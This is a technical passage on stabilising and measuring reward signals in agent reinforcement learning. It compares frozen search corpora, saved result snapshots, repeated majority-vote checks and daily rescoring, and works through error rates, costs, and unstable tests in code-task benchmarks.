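Engineers can stop results from changing, repeat checks to reduce random errors, or measure the changes as they occur. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | Drift within a group | Drift between epochs | Random errors | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus | Removed | Removed | May remain in the judge | Becomes permanent |
| One snapshot per group | Removed for matching queries | Remains | May remain in the judge | Lasts until the next snapshot |
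| Repeated checks | Little effect | No effect | Reduced | No effect |
| Daily rescoring | Little effect | Measured | Measured | Found if the true verdict is known |

A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of pages with a fixed search program. Unlike a snapshot of saved results, it can answer new queries, and it returns the same results each time a query is repeated. Qu and colleagues cite the variable rewards of live-web training as one reason for building their local collection, but they don't test how much of their agent's improvement came from removing that variation.

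Developers can't freeze the ranking of a hosted search engine. *VistaHop* uses Google results through Serper, the same service as Chen and colleagues' claim checker, and notes that Serper offers no fixed version of the ranking model. Developers can't request last month's results, so they have to save each result, recording its provider, query, time, rank, address, title and snippet. At perhaps 5 KB per search, the 3.4 million searches in the running example would take up about 17 GB.

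*VistaHop* also puts a date in any question whose answer may change. Later events don't change the correct answer to a question such as "Who was finance minister on March 1, 2026?", but they can make the evidence harder to find.

For code, *LEGO-RL* packages the libraries that the tests need into each task's image, so the tests don't depend on outside servers. However, the packaged libraries may suit only the reference solution. Ding and colleagues rebuilt this kind of library cache for 11 tasks in the Go language, chosen because their reference patches changed a library version. All 11 reference patches passed. Of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted, six failed because of the cache and passed once their own libraries were available. Because the tasks were chosen for this weakness, the result doesn't show how common the problem is. A reward system that freezes its libraries should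 therefore be tested on several correct solutions as well as the reference.

### Repeating a check

Three checks with a majority vote help if errors are independent. An error rate of e becomes

```
3e² − 2e³
```

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the rates fall to about 0.03 and 0.10, and the gap between correct and wrong answers grows from 0.70 to 0.87. In the running example, search fees would triple from $3,379 to about $10,100, and each step's searches would take 17 minutes instead of 5.6.

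Repeating a check only when it rejects an answer takes fewer runs than repeating every check, but it lets more wrong answers through. If an answer passes when either of two independent checks accepts it, the chance of rejecting a correct answer (b) falls from 0.2 to 0.04, but the chance of accepting a wrong one (a) rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

Repeating a search doesn't help against drift, since three searches in the same minute will probably return the same outdated page. The repeated searches also need to bypass the cache, or they will return the stored result each time.

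Screening tasks for unstable tests before training makes more sense than repeating every check. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that reruns a failed reference patch up to ten times. Retrying until the patch passes shows the task is solvable but can hide an unstable test, so the screening should count every failure. Ten runs have a 65% chance of exposing a test that fails 10% of the time, but only about a 10% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time.

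### Rescoring the same answers every day

Engineers can measure drift by rechecking a fixed set of answers every day. Any change in the scores must come from the checker, since the answers stay the same. Rechecking 500 answers with 33 searches each would cost about $16.50 a day, slightly less than one training step in the running example.

Checking the set twice on the first day measures the random error. Suppose 10 of the 500 verdicts differ between those two checks, and a week later 30 differ from the first day's. The extra 20 are probably due to drift, although the estimate is rough.

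The direction of the changes also matters. If 25 answers have gone from accepted to rejected and five the other way, the set's score has fallen by 4 points without any change in the policy. A similar drop in the validation curve would then be no reason to suspect the training. A more direct test is to recheck the saved validation answers from both checkpoints on the same day, so that both sets are judged against the same search results.

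The daily check should bypass the cache, because stored results would hide the drift. Checking a few answers through the cache as well shows the results the trainer receives. Separate totals for recent events, settled facts and other topics can reveal changes that cancel in the overall score. If people have labeled the answers, the same data can be used to estimate a and b for each topic. The labels need dates, since a claim that was true in March may be false in April. Some answers also need replacing as the policy changes, or the set will stop resembling those the trainer is scoring.

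Daily rescoring measures how much the rewards change, but not how much those changes harm the policy. None of the studies discussed here isolates that effect. An experiment could train the same model twice on the same questions, using one dated snapshot throughout the first run and switching between several in the second. Evaluating both policies on a separate, fixed set of evidence would show how much the drift reduced accuracy.
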